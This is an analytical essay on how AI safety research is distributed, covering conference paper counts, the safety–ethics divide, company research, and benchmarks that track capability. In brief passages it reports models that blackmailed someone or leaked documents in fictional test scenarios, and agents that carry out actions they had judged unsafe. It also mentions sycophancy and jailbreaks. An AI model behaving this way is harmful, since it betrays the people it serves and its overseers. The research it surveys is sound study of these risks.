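The 94% figure clearly distinguishes safety papers from ethics papers, but it may not distinguish them from other machine learning papers at the same conferences. Birhane and colleagues found quantitative evidence in 85% of the highly cited papers they read, and Silva and Oduro did not record the methods of papers in the general class.

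### Harm to people

Only 11.3% of safety abstracts mention a harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics abstracts. Part of this gap follows from the definitions. Ethics papers are by definition about harms to people, and mentioning "harmful content" or catastrophic risk was not enough for a safety paper to count. A paper on stopping a model from helping terrorists could therefore count as mentioning no harm to people.

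Within safety research, abstracts mention harm to people in 2% of interpretability papers, 17% of alignment training papers and 22% of red-teaming papers. The overall share rose only slightly as the field grew, from 10.6% in 2020–2022 to 11.3% in 2023–2025.

Silva and Oduro, who were particularly interested in racial harm, found that eight of the 2,182 safety abstracts mention race and none mentions Black communities. The definitions also explain some of this, because they class most research on social bias as ethics. Silva and Oduro therefore also recorded the words authors used, whatever the paper's class. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm as a safety problem.

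Some of those papers examine tools that developers use to make models safer. Researchers found that hate-speech classifiers, and methods that train a model to avoid offensive language, can harm speakers of African American English. They presented these findings as ethics research, so a safety researcher who reads only work labelled as safety could miss evidence that her own methods harm people.

### How separate the two fields are

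Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to study the separation between safety and ethics researchers. From 102,329 papers at 12 conferences, they used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 on safety or ethics, then mapped co-authorship ties among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of them. They report that 83.1% of ties link authors from the same group.

This figure exaggerates the divide because of how Roytburg and Miller labelled authors. They count someone as a pure safety author only if her papers contain safety keywords and no ethics keywords, and the reverse holds for a pure ethics author. If one of each wrote a paper together, it would contain keywords from one list or both, so at least one of them would no longer count as pure. Co-authorship between the two groups is therefore impossible by definition. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks with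 randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling doesn't correct for this.

They also stress that a few people connect safety and ethics research. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. The figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled, so most of this concentration would exist in any network where a few people have many co-authors.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to judge how much each of 3,555 safety and ethics papers engages with the other field. About 60% of the safety papers never mention ethics research, and 75% of the ethics papers never mention safety research. Most of the rest mention the other field only in passing, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify 95.4% of all the papers as disengaged.

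They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but leaving them out of a paper is poor evidence of refusal. A researcher studying one component of a neural network has little reason to discuss fairness in hiring, and probably doesn't discuss robotics either. Open hostility is rare. Only 32 papers mainly attack the other field's approach, and most of those come from ethics.

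Machine learning researchers and safety researchers both try to explain what models do, question whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure, and look for ways to build human values into AI systems.

### The critique of the safety movement, and replies to it

Silva and Oduro present their counts as part of a broader historical and philosophical critique. They draw on Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats the white, well-off man as if he represented all of humanity. In their view, AI safety repeats this mistake by calling a harm a catastrophe if it would reach such a man, but mere bias if it falls on Black people.

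Silva and Oduro also adopt an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres, who trace the safety movement's ideas to eugenics through several later movements. These include effective altruism, whose members try to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. Silva and Oduro see the same priorities in companies' safety policies. Most of these policies, though not NVIDIA's or Cohere's, require action if a model could help build weapons, carry out cyberattacks or escape control, but not if it discriminates on a large scale.

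One reply is that extinction would be worse than any other harm. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that once everyone is extinct, all other issues "cease to even matter". This is a reason to take extinction seriously, but a researcher deciding what to work on also needs to know how likely extinction is and whether her work would make it less likely. The argument also doesn't justify ignoring harms that are already happening.

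Critics respond that attention to speculative dangers takes money and talent away from work on present harms, a claim Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument. The conference data offer little support for it, since the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled while safety research was growing. But ethics research might have grown faster without competition from safety, and paper counts don't show where funding went.

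Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh object to another part of the critique, warning against attributing bad intentions to the founders of AI safety or assuming that everyone in the field is a committed longtermist. Their 2025 review partly supports them, since many authors who gave safety as their motivation were working on noisy data. This objection is weaker against Silva and Oduro, who excluded most such work and wrote about the safety of advanced systems.

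The counts can't settle the argument about eugenics. An abstract doesn't show where its authors' ideas came from, and the origin of a worry doesn't determine whether the danger is real. The scarcity of papers on catastrophic risks also makes it harder to argue that the movement's beliefs dictate what gets published. The evidence about speakers of African American English is the strongest part of the case because it doesn't depend on this history. Even people worried mainly about extinction have reason to want safeguards that work for everyone.

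### Companies and universities

Most of these studies don't separate company research from university research. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, dated January 2022 to July 2024, on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse.

Of these, 31 (39%) were about improving the use of human feedback in training, and 19 (24%) were about interpretability. Ten were about robustness and nine about testing for dangerous capabilities. Only one studied "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to behave badly so they can study the problem. None was mainly about control or about risks from interactions between AI systems.

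Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would do somewhat more research on control if outsiders showed it was promising. Silva and Oduro found only two papers on control at ten conferences up to 2025, so any increase had not yet reached the main tracks.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, extended the picture to March 2025. They compared generative AI research from five companies, the earlier three plus Meta and Microsoft, with research from six leading American universities. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. They list safety papers separately from other papers on generative AI, so the share for companies is

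255 / (255 + 1,272) = 16.7%,

and the share for universities is

438 / (438 + 3,140) = 12.2%.

Companies therefore devoted a larger share of their published research to safety than universities did, although universities published more safety papers. These shares are well above Silva and Oduro's 6.4%, partly because Strauss and colleagues looked only at generative AI papers. They also defined safety very broadly, including bias, privacy, policy and anything else that makes models safer or more reliable.

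Company safety research concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, mostly before a model's release. Research on ethics and bias was much more prominent at universities.

Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers, whether or not they were about safety, for keywords related to the risks of AI in everyday use. They found 67 company papers and 217 university papers, or 4% and 6% of each group's total. Some of the areas were:

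| Area | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 9 | 53 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| False statements and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 6 | 16 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 |

Universities published 2.3 times as many generative AI papers as companies. Companies published less than their share of the work on medicine and misinformation, but more than their share of the work on errors.

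The search was crude, so the totals could be too high or too low. It counted papers that mentioned a "hospital" or "clinician", but could miss those that mentioned only patients. It also counted papers unrelated to risk, such as those on predicting share prices, and only 18% of the finance papers were about safety.

Strauss and colleagues accuse companies of severely neglecting these risks, though by their own figures universities did only slightly better. Their case for expecting more from companies is stronger, because companies can see how people use their products, while outside researchers have to rely on reported incidents and a few collections of released conversations.

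### Research that conference counts miss

Much safety research never appears in a conference's main track. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own and that researchers often post new work as preprints or blog posts. For their 2026 study, they therefore added preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, but they left out discussions on the websites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where many safety researchers publish and debate ideas.

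Companies also describe safety work in system cards, the reports that accompany new models and explain how developers tested them, but Strauss and colleagues excluded these from their count. A company could test every new model for dangerous capabilities, publish the results only in system cards, and appear in these studies to have done no such research.

Some work stays private. Delaney and colleagues explain that a safety technique may also make a model more useful, so publishing it would help competitors. Details of a defence could also help attackers defeat it. Sometimes researchers don't want to spend time writing a paper.

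These reasons affect some topics more than others. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability fairly safe to publish, but some research on defending against attacks is safer to keep secret. Suppose a company completes 20 projects on each topic and publishes 15 of the interpretability projects but only 5 of the defence projects. Interpretability would make up 75% of the papers but half of the projects.

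A search can also miss work that companies do publish. Google DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and its researchers had released Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems. Delaney and colleagues knew about this work, but it didn't meet their search criteria, so their count for multi-agent safety remained zero.

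## What makes a safety problem attractive to researchers trained in machine learning

About 94% of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro found at leading conferences rely on automated metrics. One explanation is that people trained in machine learning look for problems that suit the field's methods, and continue to do so when they move into safety. Some safety researchers want to use this habit to bring more people into their field, while others think it leads newcomers away from the most serious dangers.

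The critics' argument makes five claims, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Machine learning rewards work that is measurable, feasible and publishable. | Fairly strong, from researchers' accounts of peer review and surveys about compute |
| Its researchers learn to prefer such work. | Weak, mostly from interviews with people who stayed in the field |
| They apply this preference to safety problems. | Some, from interviews and first-hand accounts |
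| Safety research therefore gathers where problems meet these standards. | Strong for the gathering, weak for the "therefore" |
| Those problems are not the most important ones. | Disputed, and paper counts can't settle it |

The argument could hold even if researchers don't learn to prefer measurable problems from their training. The field would have the same preference if the people who enter machine learning and stay are those who already enjoy such problems. The distinction matters mainly to anyone who wants to change that preference, because better training would help if researchers learn it, while recruiting different people would help if they bring it with them.

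### Interviews about working on alignment

Vael Gates's interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022 are the most direct evidence on whether researchers apply their field's standards to safety. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and 38 of the 97 were doctoral students. They discussed the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous, and 55 of them accepted it at some point in the conversation.

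Gates also asked many of them whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 who gave some kind of answer (not the same 55), 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of these said they would first need to learn more about the problem, or would need a more specific research question or incentives. Those who declined mostly had other priorities, interests or skills. Some wanted examples of these risks in current systems, and some felt too far from the forefront of the field to contribute.

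Fifty people gave usable answers to both questions. These counts follow from the published percentages:

| | Accepted the argument | Did not accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Already worked on long-term safety | 3 | 0 |
| Potentially interested | 9 | 4 |
| Not interested, or worked only on near-term safety | 25 | 9 |

About 32% of those who accepted the argument were interested in safety research or already working on it, compared with 31% of those who did not. If this pattern held more widely, convincing researchers that the danger is real would not be enough to change which problems they work on. In a follow-up five to six months later, 51% of participants said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% said it had led them to do anything new at work.

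This comparison is seriously flawed, however, because Gates tended not to ask about alignment work if people had rejected the arguments or thought advanced AI would never arrive, to avoid frustrating them. The 13 who rejected the argument but still answered were probably more receptive than others who rejected it. Leaving people out in this way also inflates the overall level of interest. The 13 potentially interested people were 24% of those who answered, but would be only 13% of all 97 if nobody else was interested.

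The coding was also rough, because one person who had not conducted the interviews labelled most of the answers, and Gates did not check all the labels. The wording of the question varied too. One version asked what would need to be in place for the researcher to work on these issues, which invites people to list missing conditions.

The answers fit the claim that machine learning researchers want well-defined problems, but most people would want more knowledge, a clear question and some reward before changing fields. The request for examples in current systems is more distinctive, because it would rule out work on dangers that only more advanced systems could pose.

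Some of those who asked for examples in 2022 might answer differently now. Researchers have since tested models in fictional scenarios where the models could blackmail someone or leak documents, and some did. The number of safety papers grew as this evidence appeared, but so did the number of people using language models and the number of jobs in the field.

### Persuasive texts and general support

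For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory texts on AI safety to 28 randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Their questions included how much the researchers liked each text and how much they agreed with it. The researchers preferred texts aimed at a machine learning audience, which were more technical, less philosophical and mostly written by machine learning researchers.

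The researchers may have responded to the style, the status of the writers or the conclusions. An experiment that presented the same argument in a technical and a philosophical style, under the same author's name, could help separate these explanations. One reader of the study pointed out that two of the unpopular texts, by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, were perhaps the most direct about the risk of human extinction. Carlsmith's was also very long. The reader worried that gentler introductions might persuade more people but lead them to topics less relevant to extinction.

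Machine learning researchers have long supported safety research in general. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that a strong majority of 524 surveyed people who had published at leading conferences thought safety research should be prioritized more. Yet in 2020, only 0.5% of papers at the conferences Silva and Oduro studied were about safety. Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly, and many survey respondents may have been thinking of ordinary reliability, so the gap between support and work is probably smaller than it looks.

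Such support also doesn't commit a respondent to doing the work, just as someone can sincerely want more nurses without wanting to become one. In Gates's interviews, which covered both belief and work, only three of the 55 people who accepted the alignment argument already worked on long-term safety.

### Turning a danger into a benchmark

If researchers prefer measurable problems, people who worry about AI could try to make its dangers measurable. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Thomas Woodside argued for this in 2022. In their view, the field makes progress once someone has defined a goal empirically, made it tractable and given people a reason to pursue it. They therefore advise anyone taking on a new problem to define a good metric first.

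Hendrycks and Woodside are suspicious of metrics that depend heavily on human judges, because human judging is slow, expensive and inconsistent, and academics often need an ethics board's approval to use it. Avoiding such metrics makes safety research easier to do, but it also discourages studies of how AI affects people, which are already rare.

A measurable problem can be too simple to be useful. A good small problem, or microcosm, resembles the larger one closely enough to teach researchers about it, much as a wind tunnel helps an engineer design a racing bicycle. ImageNet was a good microcosm because methods that did better on it also did better on many other image tasks. Some of the simple grid worlds in which researchers test learning agents leave out too much to be good microcosms.

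A safety benchmark should predict how models behave outside the benchmark. For example, a test of whether models lie in a card game is useful if the models that lie least in the game also lie least when they report on their own work. Checking this takes a second set of measurements, and researchers can often publish the benchmark without them.

Hendrycks and Woodside also argue that datasets and research communities last longer than methods. Language-processing techniques from before BERT are now almost entirely irrelevant. Someone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique that would still be in use, but could have built a dataset or helped future professors enter the field. Their point about professors has held up better than their point about datasets, because newer benchmarks often become too easy within a few years or even months.

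### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Hendrycks later contributed the idea for *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general capability and found a serious problem with many of them. If a benchmark measures only general capability, a company can train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety.

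They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined these into one capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differ most. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the models. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

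They measured the match with Spearman's correlation. If there are n models and no ties, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. An invented example with five models shows how it works:

| Model | Rank on capability | Rank on truthfulness quiz | Rank on resisting attacks |
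|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The squared differences add up to 2 for the quiz, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. They add up to 26 for resisting attacks, so the correlation is 1 − 156/120 = −0.30. A developer could expect to improve on the quiz just by building a more capable model, but would need to do something else to make the model better at resisting attacks.

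Some of the real results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer, were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoiding social stereotypes | −37.3% |
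| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get past safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied are closely tied to capability. They also compare each safety benchmark's correlation with a combined capability score to the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks, which was 67.5%. This comparison slightly overstates how much the safety benchmarks resemble capability benchmarks, because a single test usually correlates better with a combined score than with another single test. Since the combined score accounted for 70.8% of the variation, a typical capability benchmark should correlate with it at about √0.708, or 84%. TruthfulQA and ETHICS come close to that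 figure, but Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, is well below it at 62.1%.

Companies might put the most safety training into their best models, which would produce a correlation between capability and benchmark scores even if the benchmark measured safety well. That can't be the whole explanation for TruthfulQA, because its correlation was still 69.7% among base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

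The test has limits as a guide to choosing problems. It compares different models, but a benchmark that tracks capability can still be useful for comparing two methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues accept this but say that researchers tend to stop restricting a benchmark to such comparisons once it becomes popular. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero. The correlation also reflects how models rank, not how often they fail. If the most capable model still gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 50, the problem needs attention even though less capable models do worse.

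Still, the negative correlations are useful to someone looking for a project because they point to problems that may get worse as models improve, including flattery and knowledge of weapons. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist or emerge as models grow, and to leave those that greater scale will probably solve. They also found that intuitive arguments poorly predicted which benchmarks would correlate with capability.

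They suggest three reasons why capability work passes as safety research. People assume that anything from a safety team is about safety, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants from funders who care about safety. They offer no data on how common each is. A researcher who wants such a grant may keep the same problem and change only the stated justification, as many authors did after ICLR reviewers flagged ethical concerns.

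Newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that act by using software tools. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 of them and finds that 28 score models by fixed rules and 34 run in an isolated test environment. The benchmarks cover many risks, but their methods are still immature. In several of them, agents identify an action as unsafe and carry it out anyway, so a test of safety knowledge may be a poor guide to a model's behaviour.

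Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four such benchmarks on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are. Its main score, F1, gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. A program that answers "unsafe" every time therefore scores

2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69,

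which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that gave valid answers, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. A student who chose this benchmark because it offers a clear score could improve that score by making her model more suspicious of everything.

Wang and colleagues also found that correlations from small groups of models can be misleading. Among seven models, those better at recognising safe records on R-Judge seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks on another benchmark (a correlation of −0.64), but the correlation was only 0.02 among 18 models. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, so their strongest results are unlikely to be due to a small sample, but those models are now old and the weaker correlations could well have changed.

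### Safety methods that make better products

A safety problem can also attract researchers because solving it is useful. In *Diary of a Doomer*, the AI professor David Krueger writes that he was surprised so few AI researchers took up alignment out of curiosity, since it offered the kind of fundamental questions that scientists usually love. Before the field accepted alignment, he kept meeting students at conferences who wanted to work on it but whose professors called it a waste of time.

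Krueger says interest in alignment surged from 2020 because its methods were useful for large language models. Models such as GPT-3 had abilities that only skilled users could bring out, so getting a model to do what people wanted became an obvious technical problem with commercial value. Most researchers who took it up then did not engage seriously with the risk of extinction, though Krueger noticed more colleagues worrying about it in 2021 and 2022.

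Krueger is one observer with strong views, and he can't know what motivated most of his colleagues. But his account fits the timing of the growth in safety papers, and it suggests that researchers need a practical use for a problem as well as a way to measure it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, shows how far safety and usefulness can overlap. Researchers concerned about alignment developed it at OpenAI as a step towards supervising more advanced systems. OpenAI then reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times larger. It later used the technique in ChatGPT.

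*What just happened?* (2026), a retrospective by an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that this work differed little from what a far-sighted researcher interested only in capability would have done. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique, disagrees about its effects and thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar impact if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead.

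This history suggests that training in machine learning doesn't fully explain the pull. Several of the people involved started from the danger of advanced AI and reasoned their way to practical projects. *What just happened?* blames the wish to have an impact, along with money, prestige and closeness to power. Those motives could draw a philosopher or a physicist to the same projects.

### Searching under the streetlight

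In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment theorist John Wentworth claims that most of the field works on problems because they are easy, and that humanity's survival is unlikely to depend on these problems. He compares the field to the man in an old joke who lost his keys in a dark park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

He explains this partly by selection. Suppose Alice studies how to make an AI system report what it knows even when it could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. After a few months she understands why this is so hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves to policy work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He soon has modest results to show, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him, though neither he nor they can easily tell whether his work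 makes anyone safer.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect could be. If 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 60% of those on hard problems leave but only 20% of those on easy ones do, then after two years 8 people remain on hard problems and 32 on easy ones. Easy problems then have 80% of the researchers, even though the newcomers split evenly and nobody who stayed changed topic.

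Wentworth also thinks that people flinch from a hard problem as soon as they see no way to start, then find reasons to do something easier. He blames this on recruiting too many ordinary science students through clubs linked to effective altruism, and would rather recruit people with the technical knowledge of someone with a physics doctorate. His description of the recruits doesn't fit MATS very well. Someone involved with that programme, which pairs new safety researchers with mentors, replied that only about 20% of recent participants had been undergraduates and about half were working professionals.

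The selection explanation doesn't assume that researchers flinch, or anything about their ability. It also works whether or not the easy problems are the important ones, as Wentworth acknowledges. He assumes that most researchers are looking in the wrong place and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. His explanation therefore can't support the claim that the popular problems are less important.

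A later reviewer of the post disputed that claim, arguing that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a correct preference for problems on which people can make progress. Another commenter defended the man in the joke because he has at least some chance of finding the keys if they are under the light.

How good that defence is depends on the odds. Suppose a search under the light has a 50% chance of finding the keys if they are there, and a search of the park has a 5% chance if they are in the park instead. Searching under the light is better if the chance that the keys are there is above about 9%. If that chance is 40%, searching under the light succeeds 20% of the time and searching the park succeeds 3% of the time. If it is 2%, the figures are 1% and 4.9%.

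If 30 people are already searching under the light, one more also adds little. Wentworth's argument is therefore a stronger reason to support more people working on neglected problems than to dismiss what most safety researchers do.

A deeper objection is that abstract work gives researchers too little feedback. Someone reasoning about an ideal superintelligence may pursue a mistake for years that an experiment on a real system could have exposed. *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* criticises agent foundations, the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals, for sometimes leaving its assumptions unstated and working backwards from abstractions. Hendrycks and Woodside give a similar warning from computer vision, which researchers in the 1980s treated as a problem in applied mathematics. That approach did not solve vision, and deep learning later came to dominate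 the field.

One critic of Wentworth's post says the alignment community's biggest mistake was waiting too long to experiment with real models. Another points out that theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, so at most a few of them can be right. In that commenter's view, refusing to give up a failing approach has probably done as much harm as picking easy ones. Theoretical work also has fashions, and they can last much longer without experiments.

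Defenders of theory reply that idealised assumptions, such as unlimited computing power, are standard in science and that machine learning theorists use them too. The main disagreement is over whether today's experiments can reveal how a system more intelligent than people would behave, which defenders of theory doubt. Feedback from current systems is very useful if advanced systems closely resemble them, but researchers may get no useful feedback until it is too late if new dangers appear only once a system can escape correction.

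The history of AI offers some support to both sides. Experts who insisted that neural networks could never capture real meaning were confident and mostly wrong, which is a reason for theorists to be wary of dismissing popular work. But popularity was also a poor guide to what would matter. Another commenter recalls that many researchers looked down on training larger models because it wasn't novel, and that the GPT-3 paper attracted little attention at first.

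Wentworth, though a severe critic, makes an exception for interpretability, the largest topic among safety papers at the conferences. He considers most of this work bad, but thinks it might be on course to solve the core problems if researchers had about ten times as long as he expects them to have. So he does not think that safety research has gathered only around unimportant problems. The dispute is partly about time, because a slow route to a solution is worth much less to someone who expects dangerous systems within a few years.

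### Safety's own funders, programmes and forums

Safety researchers don't depend entirely on machine learning conferences, because they have built a separate system that offers training, money and readers, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the risks of transformative AI. Applications to the training programme MATS have grown about twentyfold in three years. Non-profit organisations such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research offer jobs outside both universities and AI companies.

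Online forums and grants can support work that a conference would reject. On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a researcher can publish a half-formed idea and get detailed criticism within days. Someone from Coefficient Giving has estimated that the organization made about $40 million of grants in a year for ambitious mathematical research on preventing misalignment. Problems on which progress is hard to measure can evidently attract money, though the estimate doesn't show how many good proposals the organization turned away.

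Separate funding weakens the influence of conferences, but funders also need some sign that a project is going well. Someone who must apply for a new grant in six months has much the same reason as a doctoral student who needs a job to choose a quick, well-defined project. One researcher who responded to Wentworth wrote that almost all junior researchers have incentives to pursue papers for too long, and that short grants had delayed their own decision to stop.

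Companies can also influence which problems their researchers choose by screening their papers. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications. Researchers took this into account when choosing projects, since few people want to spend months on something they may not be able to publish. The account is anonymous and concerns one company, but such screening would discourage work on dangers in the company's own products, even where these are easy to measure.

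The separate system has its own drawbacks. Many of its funders, researchers and company employees know one another, live in the same few places and believe that AI could soon become extremely dangerous. This helps them work quickly, but it also lets a few people's opinions shape what everyone studies. Hendrycks has called the surge of interest in explaining models' internal mechanisms misguided, and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to this work reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences.

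Peer reviewers could catch some of this, but many safety researchers think conferences are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish at conferences, they typically said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, did not know how to write conference papers, or were too busy.

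Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, presents these as reasons for safety researchers to seek criticism from outside their circle. Researchers can do this without choosing problems to please conference reviewers. For example, they can keep working on an unusual question and ask people who doubt its importance to check their methods.

### AI assistants and well-specified problems

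AI tools could strengthen the preference for measurable problems, because an AI agent probably makes faster progress on a well-specified task, where it has a score to work towards. Many safety projects consist largely of such tasks. For example, an agent can generate thousands of attacks on a model, count how many succeed and adjust the next batch. It gets much less feedback when working on what it would mean for a system to have a goal of its own, because nobody has agreed on how to recognise a good answer. Some theoretical work is also well specified, such as proving a precisely stated theorem.

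If AI speeds up work on attacks more than it speeds up formulating questions, a researcher who measures success by the number of papers has another reason to work on attacks. That advantage would disappear if AI became equally helpful at both. It could even reverse if employers and funders came to value formulating problems more because machines could do the rest.
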